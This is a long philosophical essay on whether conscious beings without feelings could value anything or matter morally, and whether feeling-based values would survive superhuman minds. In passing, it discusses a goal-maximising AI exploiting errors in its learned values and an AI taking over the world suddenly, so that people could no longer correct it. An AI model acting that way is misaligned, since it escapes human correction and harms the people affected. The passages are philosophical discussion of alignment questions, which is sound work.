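Even without coercion, each generation would start from a different idea of what is normal. Yudkowsky imagines a child who grows up in a world that abolished cancer and slavery long ago. Because the child never knew those evils, they do not feel that the world has already changed enough, and may see heartbreak as the next thing to cure. The child's parents might have kept their grief because they remembered the people they were grieving for.

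## Could beings who felt nothing value anything, and would they matter?

Pearce's posthumans would lose suffering but keep pleasure. A civilisation might go further and have neither, either because competition favoured minds without them or because designers never built in the capacity for them. Its members could still be conscious of seeing the stars, following proofs and remembering their friends, but nothing would feel good or bad to them.

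David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls such beings "philosophical Vulcans". The Vulcans of Star Trek, by contrast, presumably feel pain and pleasure, and they have ordinary emotions that they have learned to control, except for an outburst every few years. Philosophical Vulcans also differ from philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings that behave like humans but have no experience at all.

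A Vulcan has less feeling than people might imagine. Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, describes an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has removed all bodily sensation, but who is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan would not feel even that pleasure, or the satisfaction of finishing a proof.

No known human is entirely without feelings. Jo Cameron has almost no negative feelings but plenty of positive ones, while people with anhedonia, a symptom of depression, have little capacity for pleasure. Some people suspect that Vulcans are impossible because every experience is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions seem neutral. They do, but they occur in minds that also have feelings, so they don't show that a whole mind could be neutral.

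Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, doubts that a being as complex as a human could behave fairly normally without feelings. He takes the idea more seriously for simpler animals, and once wondered whether insects might perceive the world without feeling pain. But in 2022, Gibbons and colleagues found that bumblebees were more willing to use harmfully hot feeders when the food there was sweeter than at the cool ones. Researchers count such trade-offs as evidence of pain, so bees now look less like natural Vulcans. Machines may be better candidates. Chalmers thinks AI is closer to perception and thought than to feeling, so the first conscious machines might be Vulcans.

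### Could a Vulcan want anything?

Kant doubted that beings who felt nothing could value anything. In a lecture passage on metaphysics that Chalmers quotes, he imagined taking away rational beings' capacity for pleasure and displeasure while expanding their knowledge as far as one likes. He thought they would know every object but nothing would move them, and "everything would be the same to them". These beings sound a little like Elliot, who could list his options but not choose between them, although Elliot still had motives.

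The philosopher Galen Strawson also tied desire to feeling. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and can't act, but care deeply about the local weather. If they can want sunshine, wanting is not essentially a tendency to act. Strawson thought it had more to do with being pleased or displeased by how things turn out.

Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine having it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena is unhappy that Demetrius doesn't love her, but she enjoys imagining that he does, which explains why unrequited love is bittersweet. A Vulcan in her place would feel neither pleasure nor displeasure, so on this theory it would not want Demetrius's love.

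Smithies supports the theory with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he doesn't think anything good will come of it. He is simply in a state that makes him turn on radios. Quinn thought this state gave the man no reason to do it, even if doing it had no downside for him. Smithies agrees, and says this is because the man takes no pleasure in the thought of the radios being on. He thinks a Vulcan's projects are pointless for the Vulcan in the same way.

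Chalmers answers that Vulcans are not much like the radio man. A Vulcan scientist works because she judges that knowledge is important, and she can say why. He argues that Vulcans would lack desires that rest on feeling, such as wanting a good meal because one will enjoy it, but could have unemotional desires that rest on a judgement of value.

Smithies objects that a judgement like this can't justify anything by itself. If the scientist has no reason to think knowledge is important, her belief is unjustified and can't justify her work. If she does have a reason, that reason justifies the work, and the belief only passes the justification along. He thinks pleasure can end this regress, because people can be pleased about something for its own sake. Chalmers points out that the same regress arises for beliefs about mathematics, and that philosophers have familiar ways to stop it there, such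 as appealing to intuitions that need no further support.

Pleasure also may not make such a difference. If the radio man felt a little pleasure when he imagined a room full of working radios, his project would make slightly more sense, but most people would still want to know what was good about it.

Smithies and Chalmers both think beliefs about value can move someone to act without any feeling. Smithies accepts, for example, that a person might do their duty because they believe it is right, while taking no pleasure in it and having no desire to do it. So neither philosopher has to accept Kant's prediction. They disagree about whether being moved in this way counts as wanting, and about whether success would be good for the one who succeeds.

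A Vulcan mother could therefore judge her son's welfare important, protect him for centuries and refuse any substitute for him. That would meet most of Frankfurt's conditions for love, though she would not suffer when things went badly for him. Chalmers concedes that someone could define caring so that it requires feeling, but he thinks she would still value her son in some sense.

### Wanting without liking

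Chalmers also appeals to the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems. As Smithies describes the experiments, Berridge gave rats amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, and they ran faster towards sugary food but did not lick their lips more often when they ate it. Rats could even be driven to eat food that seemed to disgust them. Rats with very little dopamine showed so little interest in food that they could starve unless someone fed them, but they still showed the usual signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar.

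*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that liking comes from a small and fragile brain circuit, while the dopamine system for wanting is large and robust. This may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. It also suggests that an engineer could weaken an upload's pleasures without weakening its drive.

The rats in these experiments could still like things, so the experiments don't show that an animal unable to like anything would want anything. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends partly on what it has learned about rewards. A rat that had never enjoyed food might never have learned to run towards it. A designer could perhaps avoid this problem by building in the drive directly.

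The same paper explains that Berridge's "wanting" is a craving triggered by cues, such as the sight of food. Ordinary wanting has a goal one can state, such as finding a cure for a disease. A Vulcan's desire to advance science would be ordinary wanting, which the rat experiments did not test.

Facial reactions are also an uncertain guide to feeling. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats without a working forebrain, and babies born without most of theirs, make the typical faces in response to sweet tastes. If they feel nothing, "liking" as measured by these faces can occur without felt pleasure.

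Smithies compares the rats that pursue disgusting food to the radio man, because both have an urge but no reason to act on it. A civilisation driven by such urges might work tirelessly for things none of its members considered worthwhile. Chalmers's Vulcans are supposed to be better off because they endorse their goals. Berridge's findings help to show that drive and pleasure can occur separately, but the case that Vulcans could value things depends mainly on their capacity for judgement.

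### One human or five Vulcans

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions, as a dog does and a cup does not. To test whether Vulcans have it, Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one ordinary human or five other beings. He would save the human if the five were zombies, but would save the five if they were Vulcans. He also says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel. In a choice between one human and one Vulcan, the human's future joy or suffering might decide it, but he considers the two killings roughly equally serious.

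Smithies agrees about the zombies but thinks the reaction to the Vulcans proves little. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a drive to work, even though nothing is good or bad for the rainforest from its own point of view. The rainforest matters because of its effects on beings who do have moral status. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if it affected nobody else, but someone who doesn't share that intuition will need an argument.

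Chalmers offers an argument based on people with a narrow emotional range. Suppose most people's feelings run from −10 to +10, while Nell's run from −0.1 to +0.1. If Nell matters as much as anyone else, it would be strange if losing her last traces of feeling made her stop mattering. If she matters only a hundredth as much, then real people with flat moods matter less than excitable people, which Chalmers finds monstrous.

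Smithies could reply that moral status depends on whether someone can feel at all, not how much. Nell's life can go slightly better or worse for her, while a Vulcan's can't. This avoids ranking people by temperament, but it still makes an enormous moral difference depend on a tiny psychological one. That is awkward for anyone who draws a sharp line, including Chalmers, who needs to explain what happens between a mind with the faintest conscious thoughts and a mind with none.

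### The blob on the ocean floor

Smithies's own test case is a blob that drifts along the bottom of the ocean. In the simplest version, its only experience is an occasional brightness, which it neither enjoys nor misses. The blob is conscious, but it is hard to see how anyone could benefit it. Smithies thinks the same would be true if it could also see colours and think "that is red", so long as it remained indifferent to everything, including its own survival. He says that if he were going to be permanently comatose, he would not prefer having a monotonous tune playing in his head to having no experience at all.

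His argument against the moral status of Vulcans goes roughly like this:

1. A being has moral status only if things can be good or bad for it.
2. Things can be good or bad for a being only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
3. Attitudes give a being such reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure or displeasure.
4. Vulcans can't feel either, so they have no moral status.

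Step 2 comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who held that what is good for someone must be somehow connected to what they would find attractive if they were rational and aware. The blob example makes this plausible. Step 3 depends on the radio man example and is easier to resist, because a Vulcan, unlike the radio man, believes its goals are worthwhile.

Chalmers is unsure about the blob. He leans towards the view that any conscious being matters to some extent, and that a being capable of conscious thought matters fully. He calls this a starting point and admits that neither claim is obvious.

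Luke Roelofs takes a middle position, which Joshua Shepherd sets out in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*. Roelofs thinks a being has moral status if it has conscious states that can motivate it. These include pain and joy, but also a calm judgement that something is worth doing. Vulcans with projects therefore matter, while the blob does not. Chalmers worries that this would exclude "pure thinkers", minds that think about mathematics all day with no sensations, feelings or motivation. He believes killing one would be very seriously wrong. But a pure thinker may well want to go on thinking, in which case Roelofs can include it.

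Shepherd asks why the motivation has to be conscious, since a zombie also has plans and acts on them. The richness of Vulcans' experience might explain why they matter, but if an experience of slight brightness is worth nothing, it is unclear why many similar experiences would be worth more. Shepherd thinks the best explanation is that consciousness puts Vulcans directly in touch with valuable things, but he points out that a zombie could also know that a painting was beautiful or a sacrifice noble, and plan accordingly.

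Shepherd discusses Shelly Kagan's example of a scientist who is about to dissect a small robot while its mother begs for its life. Neither robot is conscious. Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong. Uriah Kriegel replies that only a seriously confused person would think that rearranging metal plates harms anyone. Shepherd is very tempted to say that zombies matter, but he concludes that none of these views is compelling and that these conflicting intuitions should make everyone less confident.

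Smithies and Shepherd agree that it is hard to include Vulcans while excluding zombies. Smithies excludes both, while Shepherd is tempted to include them. Roelofs's view best fits most people's reactions to the cases, since it includes the Vulcan scientist and excludes the blob and the zombie. But it still needs an explanation of what consciousness adds to a plan. Chalmers suggests that only a conscious being can find anything meaningful, though he calls this speculative.

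### A civilisation of Vulcans

Suppose two million Vulcans had lived in the distant settlement that the stellar flare destroyed. The table compares what each view implies about them and about the members of a society like the one Bostrom describes, in which nobody is conscious.

| View | Do the Vulcans matter for their own sake? | Do members of the unconscious society? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes, about as much as humans | Probably not |
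| Roelofs | Yes, if they had conscious motives | No |
| Smithies | No | No |
| Shepherd | Perhaps, if they could know and pursue what is valuable | Perhaps, for the same reason |

Smithies can say that something of value was lost, because he thinks a world with consciousness is better than a world of zombies, much as a planet full of plants seems better than bare rock. But he would say that the flare did not harm the Vulcans themselves.

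A blog post, *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), suggests instead that a Vulcan's welfare stays at zero, so nothing is good or bad for it as long as it remains a Vulcan. But a Vulcan could gain the capacity for feeling and still be the same individual, so we could have a reason to give it that capacity for its own sake. Making a zombie conscious would be more like creating someone new. If this is right, the flare deprived two million individuals of lives that might have become wonderful.

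Uncertainty about these views has different implications for existing Vulcans and for plans to create new ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Vulcans matter as much as humans and a 90% chance that they don't matter at all. On average, saving two million Vulcans would then count for as much as saving 200,000 humans, which is a strong reason to protect the settlement. But replacing two million humans with Vulcans would carry a 90% chance of leaving nobody who mattered.

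The theory a civilisation accepts could also affect how many Vulcans there are. Chalmers points out that people who think only feeling matters might build AI systems without it to avoid causing harm. A civilisation that accepted Smithies's view might fill its factories with Vulcans for that reason and treat them as tools. If Chalmers is right, it would be mistreating beings who mattered as much as humans.

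Whether Vulcans matter is separate from whether anyone should want to become one. A prisoner matters as much as a free person, but that is no reason to want to be a prisoner. Chalmers, who argues more strongly than anyone else discussed here that Vulcans matter, says he would certainly not choose to become one, because their experience is so much poorer than ours. Shepherd finds the prospect chilling. If a Vulcan's welfare is always zero, becoming one would be an improvement only for someone whose life would otherwise contain more bad than good.

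A Vulcan offered feelings would face the opposite choice. It could not look forward to joy, and *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* suggests that it might not even understand what it means for something to be wonderful. A Vulcan that had once been human might at least remember that it used to think some things were wonderful.

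## Can values that rest on feeling survive superhuman cognition?

A Vulcan that used to be human might ask whether the things it once found wonderful still are. They could be as valuable as ever if its joy had only revealed their value, as a smoke alarm reveals smoke, but they would have no value left if it had consisted in the joy they brought. Posthumans who kept their feelings might instead come to distrust love and pity because they understood so completely how evolution produced them.

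### Four ways a value can rest on feeling

Someone who says that a value rests on feeling may mean any of these:

- A feeling caused us to hold the value. People may believe in repaying favours because gratitude helped their ancestors keep allies.
- A feeling is how we detect the value. A woman may sense from her own unease that a joke humiliated somebody, before she can say why.
- Being valuable consists in producing or meriting a feeling. Being funny, for instance, may be nothing more than amusing people, or deserving to.
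- The feeling is itself what we value, like the joy of seeing an old friend.

What happens to the value depends on which of these is true:

| How the value rests on feeling | If the feeling goes | If the feeling stays and everyone understands its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling caused us to hold it | It can continue from habit or for other reasons | People may doubt it, if the cause had nothing to do with its truth |
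| Feeling detects it | It remains, but people miss new cases of it | People learn when to trust the feeling |
| Being valuable consists in producing or meriting a feeling | It depends on whose feelings count | Little changes |
| The feeling is what we value | It goes too | Little changes, since understanding a joy doesn't usually spoil it |

Many values rest on feeling in several ways at once. Pity may have led people to value kindness to frightened children, and it also helps them notice when a child needs comforting. The child's relief is part of what makes the kindness good. If adults lost their pity, the child's relief would be worth as much as before but would probably be less common.

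The adults could try to build a replacement for pity, much as people who can't smell gas buy a gas detector. A gas detector is easy to test because chemists can measure gas in other ways, but there is no agreed measure of cruelty or kindness to test a replacement for pity against.

### From Hume to rational sentimentalism

Sentimentalist views hold that value or moral judgement depends on emotional responses. David Hume gave sentimentalism its classic form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He said that readers who examined a deliberate murder would find motives, thoughts and actions, but would not find the wickedness until they noticed their own disapproval. He also argued that moral judgements can't come from reason alone, because they move people to act and reason alone never does.

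Hume thought moral judgments rest on corrected feelings, not on every passing reaction. We feel more strongly about a theft next door than about one in ancient Greece, and we correct for this by taking a more general point of view, much as we allow for distance when we judge how big something is. A superintelligence might make such corrections far better than we do. But if it had no feelings to correct, on Hume's account it could know every fact about a murder and find nothing wrong with it.

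*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) gives a more exact definition, on which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing something to be wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving for a drug doesn't value the drug. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can. People can therefore be wrong about what is a value. A man may think fame is a value and find, once he properly imagines being famous, that he doesn't want to want it.

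Wanting to want something needn't involve any feeling, so a mind with desires but no feelings could still have values in Lewis's sense. But it might be unable to meet his ideal conditions if nobody can fully imagine love without having felt it.

Others doubt that "valuable" means what Lewis said it does. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes someone who cares a lot about spotless surroundings but doubts that spotlessness has great value. If that doubt makes sense, being valuable isn't simply a matter of what we are disposed to value. Svavarsdóttir suggests that Lewis's theory may work better as a proposal to reform our concept of value than as an account of it.

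D'Arms and Jacobson, in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), limit themselves to values tied to particular emotions, such as the shameful, the funny and the fearsome. They think some emotions are "natural", meaning that these emotions have the same goal in every culture even though different things set them off. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they provisionally list amusement, anger, contempt, disgust, envy, fear, guilt, jealousy, joy, pity, regret, shame and sorrow as natural emotions, but not love.

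On their view, a thing is fearsome if fear is a fitting response to it, whether or not anyone is afraid. A soldier crossing a minefield may have an excellent reason not to be afraid, because fear would make his hands shake, but the minefield is still fearsome. Similarly, a shameful trait gives even a shameless person a reason to be ashamed.

This may not protect such values from every change in posthuman psychology, because D'Arms and Jacobson claim only that these values give reasons to humans, "if not to all rational agents". An upload that had recently deleted its shame might still be human enough for the reasons to apply, but a mind designed without shame might not be. In that case, D'Arms and Jacobson could not criticise it for being shameless.

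Philosophers also dispute what makes an emotion fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson say that nobody can specify what fear fits without referring to fear. Berker challenges this claim in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025). If Berker is right, a mind that had never been afraid might still work out exactly which things were fearsome. *The alchemists* (2025) doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can both ground values such as fearsomeness in facts about human sentiments and treat those values as fundamental.

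### Would cruelty still be bad if nobody minded?

Suppose that in the year 3000 a gang steals a copy of an upload and torments it for fun. Almost anybody alive today would find this repellent. By 3000, however, people have edited out that reaction because it made them miserable, and the gang's neighbours watch with mild interest. Whether "cruelty is bad" is still true depends on what the sentence means:

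| What "cruelty is bad" means | Today | In 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty repels people as they actually are today | True | True |
| Cruelty repels whoever is judging | True | False |
| Cruelty merits repulsion | True | True |

The word "poisonous" could work in either of the first two ways. Suppose a pill made everyone immune to death cap mushrooms. Death caps would still be poisonous if the word means harmful to people with the bodies they have today, but not if it means harmful to whoever is eating them. People who disagreed about which reading was right would be disagreeing about the meaning of the word, not about mushrooms.

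Tying the meaning of "bad" to people as they are today is attractive because it implies that nobody can make cruelty acceptable by making everyone indifferent to it. It also lets us say truly that the gang will do something bad even though none of its neighbours will mind.

But it gives the neighbours very little reason to care. They can agree that cruelty repels people of our time, just as they would agree that death caps used to kill people, and carry on watching. They might also use their own word "bad" for whatever repels them. Then "cruelty is bad" would be true in our language and false in theirs, and neither side would be mistaken.

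Lewis admitted that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed.

Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, explains why this is uncomfortable. Someone who loves Leningrad doesn't think that a person who prefers Berlin has made a mistake. Smith dislikes people who grin constantly, but he would readily get rid of that dislike if he had a method and a motive. If our concern for justice is a preference of the same kind, we might as well consider getting rid of it too. It doesn't help to add that we dislike the thought of becoming unjust, because if we had turned out selfish, we would have disliked the thought of becoming just.

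A civilisation that could edit its minds would have the method Smith was missing, and might often have the motive.

Smith's own solution is that reason requires some moral concern. If someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to some degree desirable, and anyone who sees this but has no desire to help is irrational, like someone who wants an end but ignores the means to it. On this view, the neighbours in 3000 would be making a mistake. But Smith accepts that there may be no valid principles of this kind, in which case we would have to revise our idea of rightness.

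The view in the third row of the table avoids the problem if something makes cruelty merit repulsion regardless of what anyone feels. That is close to moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. Realists have to explain how creatures like us could have found out which things are good or bad.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that realists can't give a good explanation of how evolution's influence on our values relates to the truths about value that they think hold independently of our attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection had an enormous influence on what humans value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. Had we evolved more like lions, males might feel called on to kill other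 males' cubs, and females might not hold it against them. Had we evolved more like social insects, we might hardly value our own survival except as a benefit to the colony.

Street thinks natural selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, and that these shaped the judgements people make when they reflect. Selection probably didn't act directly on moral opinions. She calls the evolutionary story speculative, but thinks its outline is secure enough to build on.

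A realist must then explain how selection relates to the independent truths about value. One option is that the two are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but only by an extraordinary fluke, so the realist should conclude that most of our values are probably mistaken.

Street argues that when people try to correct their values by reasoning, they can only test some of them against others, and all of them came from the same source. A superintelligence that started with human values would have the same problem, because greater reasoning power wouldn't give it an independent starting point. It could find every inconsistency among those values, but it could only decide which to give up by consulting the rest.

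The realist's other option is to say that selection helped our ancestors see the truth about value, since creatures that knew what they had reason to do survived better. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. A parent who feels that she must act when her child is in danger will do so, and more of her children will live, whether or not the feeling matches any independent truth about value. On this account a value connects a situation with a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface.

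Street argues that pain is bad at least partly because the sufferer takes it to be bad. This challenges realism, which pain appears to support because its badness seems so obvious. She asks us to imagine a patient with a broken leg whose medication makes him enjoy the sensation. He has plenty of other reasons to let his leg heal, but it's hard to believe that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it.

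A realist could accept this and say it is true, whatever anyone believes, that sensations people hate are bad for them. This makes little difference to the stolen upload. On either view, its torment is bad for it because of its own reaction, which the neighbours' edits have not changed.

### Does impartial benevolence escape?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) replied in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that Street's argument threatens some values much more than others. They defend universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good is no more important than anyone else's "from the point of view of the universe", a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

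Schultz, in *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review of the 2014 book in which they developed the argument, sets out their tests for an intuition of the highest reliability:

1. After careful reflection, it seems self-evident.
2. Other careful thinkers reach it independently.
3. No plausible explanation traces it to a process that doesn't track truth.

Partiality fails the last test, since evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think universal benevolence passes, because caring equally about strangers would not have helped anyone leave more descendants. They say we grasp it through reason, which evolved because it solved practical problems but also let people discover truths with no survival value, such as those of advanced mathematics.

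If they are right, a more intelligent civilisation should become more impartial as it understands itself better. Its members would conclude that natural selection produced their special concern for their own children, but that universal benevolence is a truth they discovered.

*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) raises the most damaging objection. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. For that we need beliefs such as that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If such explanations undermine partiality, they also undermine the beliefs that suffering is bad and that love and friendship are good for people. Universal benevolence would survive, but we would have no justified beliefs about what is good for people. If some defence saves the belief that suffering is bad,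 a similar defence may save partiality.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had answered that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, this gives no reason to prefer one to another. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they find out they all believe in him because somebody brainwashed them, they shouldn't simply go back to arguing.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article with the same title as theirs, doubts the contrast for a different reason. Sidgwick firmly denied that parents self-evidently have stronger duties to their own children than to others whose happiness depends on them just as much. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree, and points out that they could appeal to self-evidence too. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason,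 Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that evolution can also explain benevolence.

Crisp thinks impartiality has some advantage. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants are willing to waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give up their own good for others and attach no importance to which life is theirs. Those on the first planet seem less rational to him. This supports impartiality over selfishness, but it is a weak objection to a mother who would give up her own good for her son's.

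### Love for a particular person

Suppose a rescue ship can reach either a woman's son or two strangers, and all three would have equally good lives. Under universal benevolence, she should send it to the strangers. She need not stop loving her son, but her love gives his life no extra weight in the decision.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer allow for special duties to one's children, provided the justification doesn't start from how strongly we feel about them. Singer discusses such an "impartial justification of partiality" in *Outsiders* (2004). The usual version is that children do better when particular adults are devoted to them, so even an impartial planner would want parents to love their own children more than other people's.

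This justification depends on facts that technology could change. In Bostrom's solved world, machines look after children better than parents do, so the planner would lose the main reason for encouraging devotion. Parents and children might still enjoy loving each other, and the planner could count that enjoyment as a reason to encourage devotion. But the planner would have the same reason to encourage anything else they would enjoy as much.

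Sentimentalists can object earlier in the argument by giving up realism, which is Street's own response to her dilemma. In the antirealist version she uses as an illustration, what we have reason to do depends on which of our evaluative attitudes would survive scrutiny in light of the others, regardless of what first caused them. On this view, a mother who learns why evolution made parents love their children has a reason to give up her love only if it conflicts with something else she cares about.

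Some kinds of partiality would probably fail that test. Someone who favours members of their own race may find, on reflection, that this conflicts with their sympathy for the people it harms and with their belief in fairness. A mother's love for her son can usually pass, though she might conclude that it shouldn't decide where public rescue ships go. So understanding can change what a sentimentalist values without making love look like an illusion.

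The same reply makes love more vulnerable to editing. If value depends on the attitudes of valuers, posthumans who never had any attachments would not be missing a truth about love. We could still say, from our own point of view, that their world lacks something valuable, but they could understand exactly what we meant and have no reason to change.

### What intelligence alone guarantees

The philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that people who thought well enough about ethics would come to agree. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles:

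- Kantian ethics looks for principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal.
- Contractualism looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- Rule consequentialism looks for principles that would make things go best if everyone followed them.

He compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

Parfit also thought that some preferences are irrational however consistently someone holds them. His example is a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any agony he will feel on a Tuesday, even though it will hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit thought the man was ignoring an obvious reason to avoid that agony, and a mind that responded well to reasons would not share his indifference.

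In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use that skill to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom said the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right about motivation, because even if moral beliefs can move an agent to act, a designer could give the agent other desires strong enough to outweigh them.

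Yudkowsky adds a reason to expect beliefs, but not goals, to converge. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), quotes him as saying that reality "hits back" when a prediction is wrong. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will build bridges that fall down, but one with the wrong goals can still build excellent bridges, even if they lead to the wrong places.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Parfit was describing what people would believe if they responded properly to reasons, while Bostrom was describing what a capable planner could want. A superintelligence with the Tuesday indifference could schedule all its painful repairs for Tuesdays and still achieve everything it was trying to do. Parfit would call it irrational, but it would still count as superintelligent. To turn Parfit's hope into a forecast, one would have to show that becoming better at planning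 also makes a mind more responsive to reasons.

Human experts show little sign of converging on ethics. Crisp says that agreement looks as distant as it did a century ago. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admire Parfit and share his belief in objective reasons, but they reject the theory he thought everyone could converge on, because it leaves out the form of utilitarianism they defend. Even if philosophers did agree, they all start with human feelings, so their agreement would not show that a mind without those feelings would agree too.

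Bostrom's thesis is limited as a forecast because it is about what is possible, not what is likely. Some posthumans would begin as uploads with human goals, and designers will presumably not choose their machines' goals at random. The thesis rules out only the assumption that intelligence will produce good goals by itself, so a posthuman's love for anyone would have to come from its ancestry, design or upbringing.

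### How much can go missing?

Yudkowsky (2009) made a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile*, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards we use to improve them. He would be happy with a future of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thought such a future would come about only if somebody wanted it, and that the wish for variety and wonder is itself a human value.

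In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. He argued that most goal-directed minds would explore only until further searching was no longer useful, and then repeat the best thing they had found. He was replying to people who expect any successful mind to seek novelty because exploring is useful. A second mind might value the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had found a perfect lover when nobody was there. A third might make real discoveries with no one to enjoy them.

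Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most damage the future, though he calls making such a list a fool's errand. The list doesn't include love, fear or sadness, but love would presumably be hard to have without sympathy.

How fragile value is depends partly on how its ingredients combine. Suppose a good future needs consciousness, pleasure, variety, contact with reality and love, and that each gets a score from 0 to 1. One could find the value of the whole by multiplying the scores or by averaging them:

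| | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| One ingredient missing, the others perfect | 0 | 0.80 |
| Every ingredient at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Consciousness may well multiply the value of other things, since pleasure and love are worth little if nobody experiences them. Love seems more likely to add value than to multiply it. A future full of curious, happy, solitary minds would lack a great deal, but it would very likely be worth more than a universe of paperclips.

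Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, argues that real errors are likely to be slight inaccuracies rather than the complete omission of a value. Yudkowsky's examples involve someone who writes down a list of values and leaves one out completely, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learned about human flourishing from many examples would probably get everything roughly right, just as image generators draw convincing faces. Grace adds that people could keep correcting a slightly wrong system unless it took over the world very suddenly.

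One reader replied that a system trying to maximise its score would search for and exploit mistakes in what it had learned. The risk is greatest at extremes. Two measures of happiness may give the same result for every life anyone has lived, but rank completely different arrangements of a galaxy as the best possible.

Carlsmith points out that the fragility argument, if it works, applies to some humans as well as to AIs, which is more than Yudkowsky wanted to prove. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss inside a simulation. If small differences in values ruin everything under extreme optimisation, these people are about as dangerous to the future Yudkowsky wants as a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the hope that humans would agree after enough reflection. The argument is therefore also a reason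 not to let any one mind, even one with ordinary human feelings, optimise everything.

### Goals without the feelings behind them

A civilisation might try to keep its values as goals after the feelings behind them had gone. For example, it might delete pity and indignation but keep its law against cruelty and ten million recorded verdicts. This could be quite stable, because an agent usually has reason to protect its present goals.

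Then a new kind of case comes up. An owner pauses an upload for a century as a joke. The upload feels nothing, and when it wakes up its friends have all moved on. The judges consider three rules, each of which fits every verdict on record:

- Cruelty is causing pain for amusement.
- Cruelty is overriding someone's will for amusement.
- Cruelty is treating someone as though they didn't matter.

The pause itself wasn't cruel under the first rule, because it didn't hurt, but it probably was under the others. In the past these rules almost always led to the same verdict, because people who overrode others for fun usually hurt them too. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track for several stops and then end in different cities. More intelligence would help the judges see what each rule implies, but it wouldn't settle which rule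 they should follow.

People with feelings can also draw on their emotional responses. Svavarsdóttir describes the standard way of finding out whether something has basic value, which is to get clear about what it is like and see whether you respond to it emotionally and are moved to care about it for its own sake. In this case, people would imagine waking up after the century and notice their horror.

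The judges could ask a machine to predict that horror. A superintelligence might forecast human reactions better than humans can, and it wouldn't need to share them, just as a colour-blind scientist can tell red from green with an instrument. But the judges would have to choose whose reactions to predict, since crowds used to enjoy public executions. If the machine copied the feelings of one period, it would preserve that period's mistakes.

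Humans corrected some of those mistakes partly through other feelings, as sympathy for the condemned came to outweigh the excitement of watching them die. To predict where such changes would have led, the machine would have to follow people as they met new cases, argued, felt ashamed and changed their minds. Svavarsdóttir suggests that going through such thought and emotion may be the point of asking what is valuable. If so, an oracle who simply announced the answer would be unwelcome, because it would deprive people of that process.

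A civilisation that had deleted its feelings might need only a rough model of a person to predict a few reactions, but it might need to simulate whole people to predict centuries of moral change. If emulations that detailed can feel, the civilisation would have brought back the feelings it deleted in order to find out what its own laws meant.
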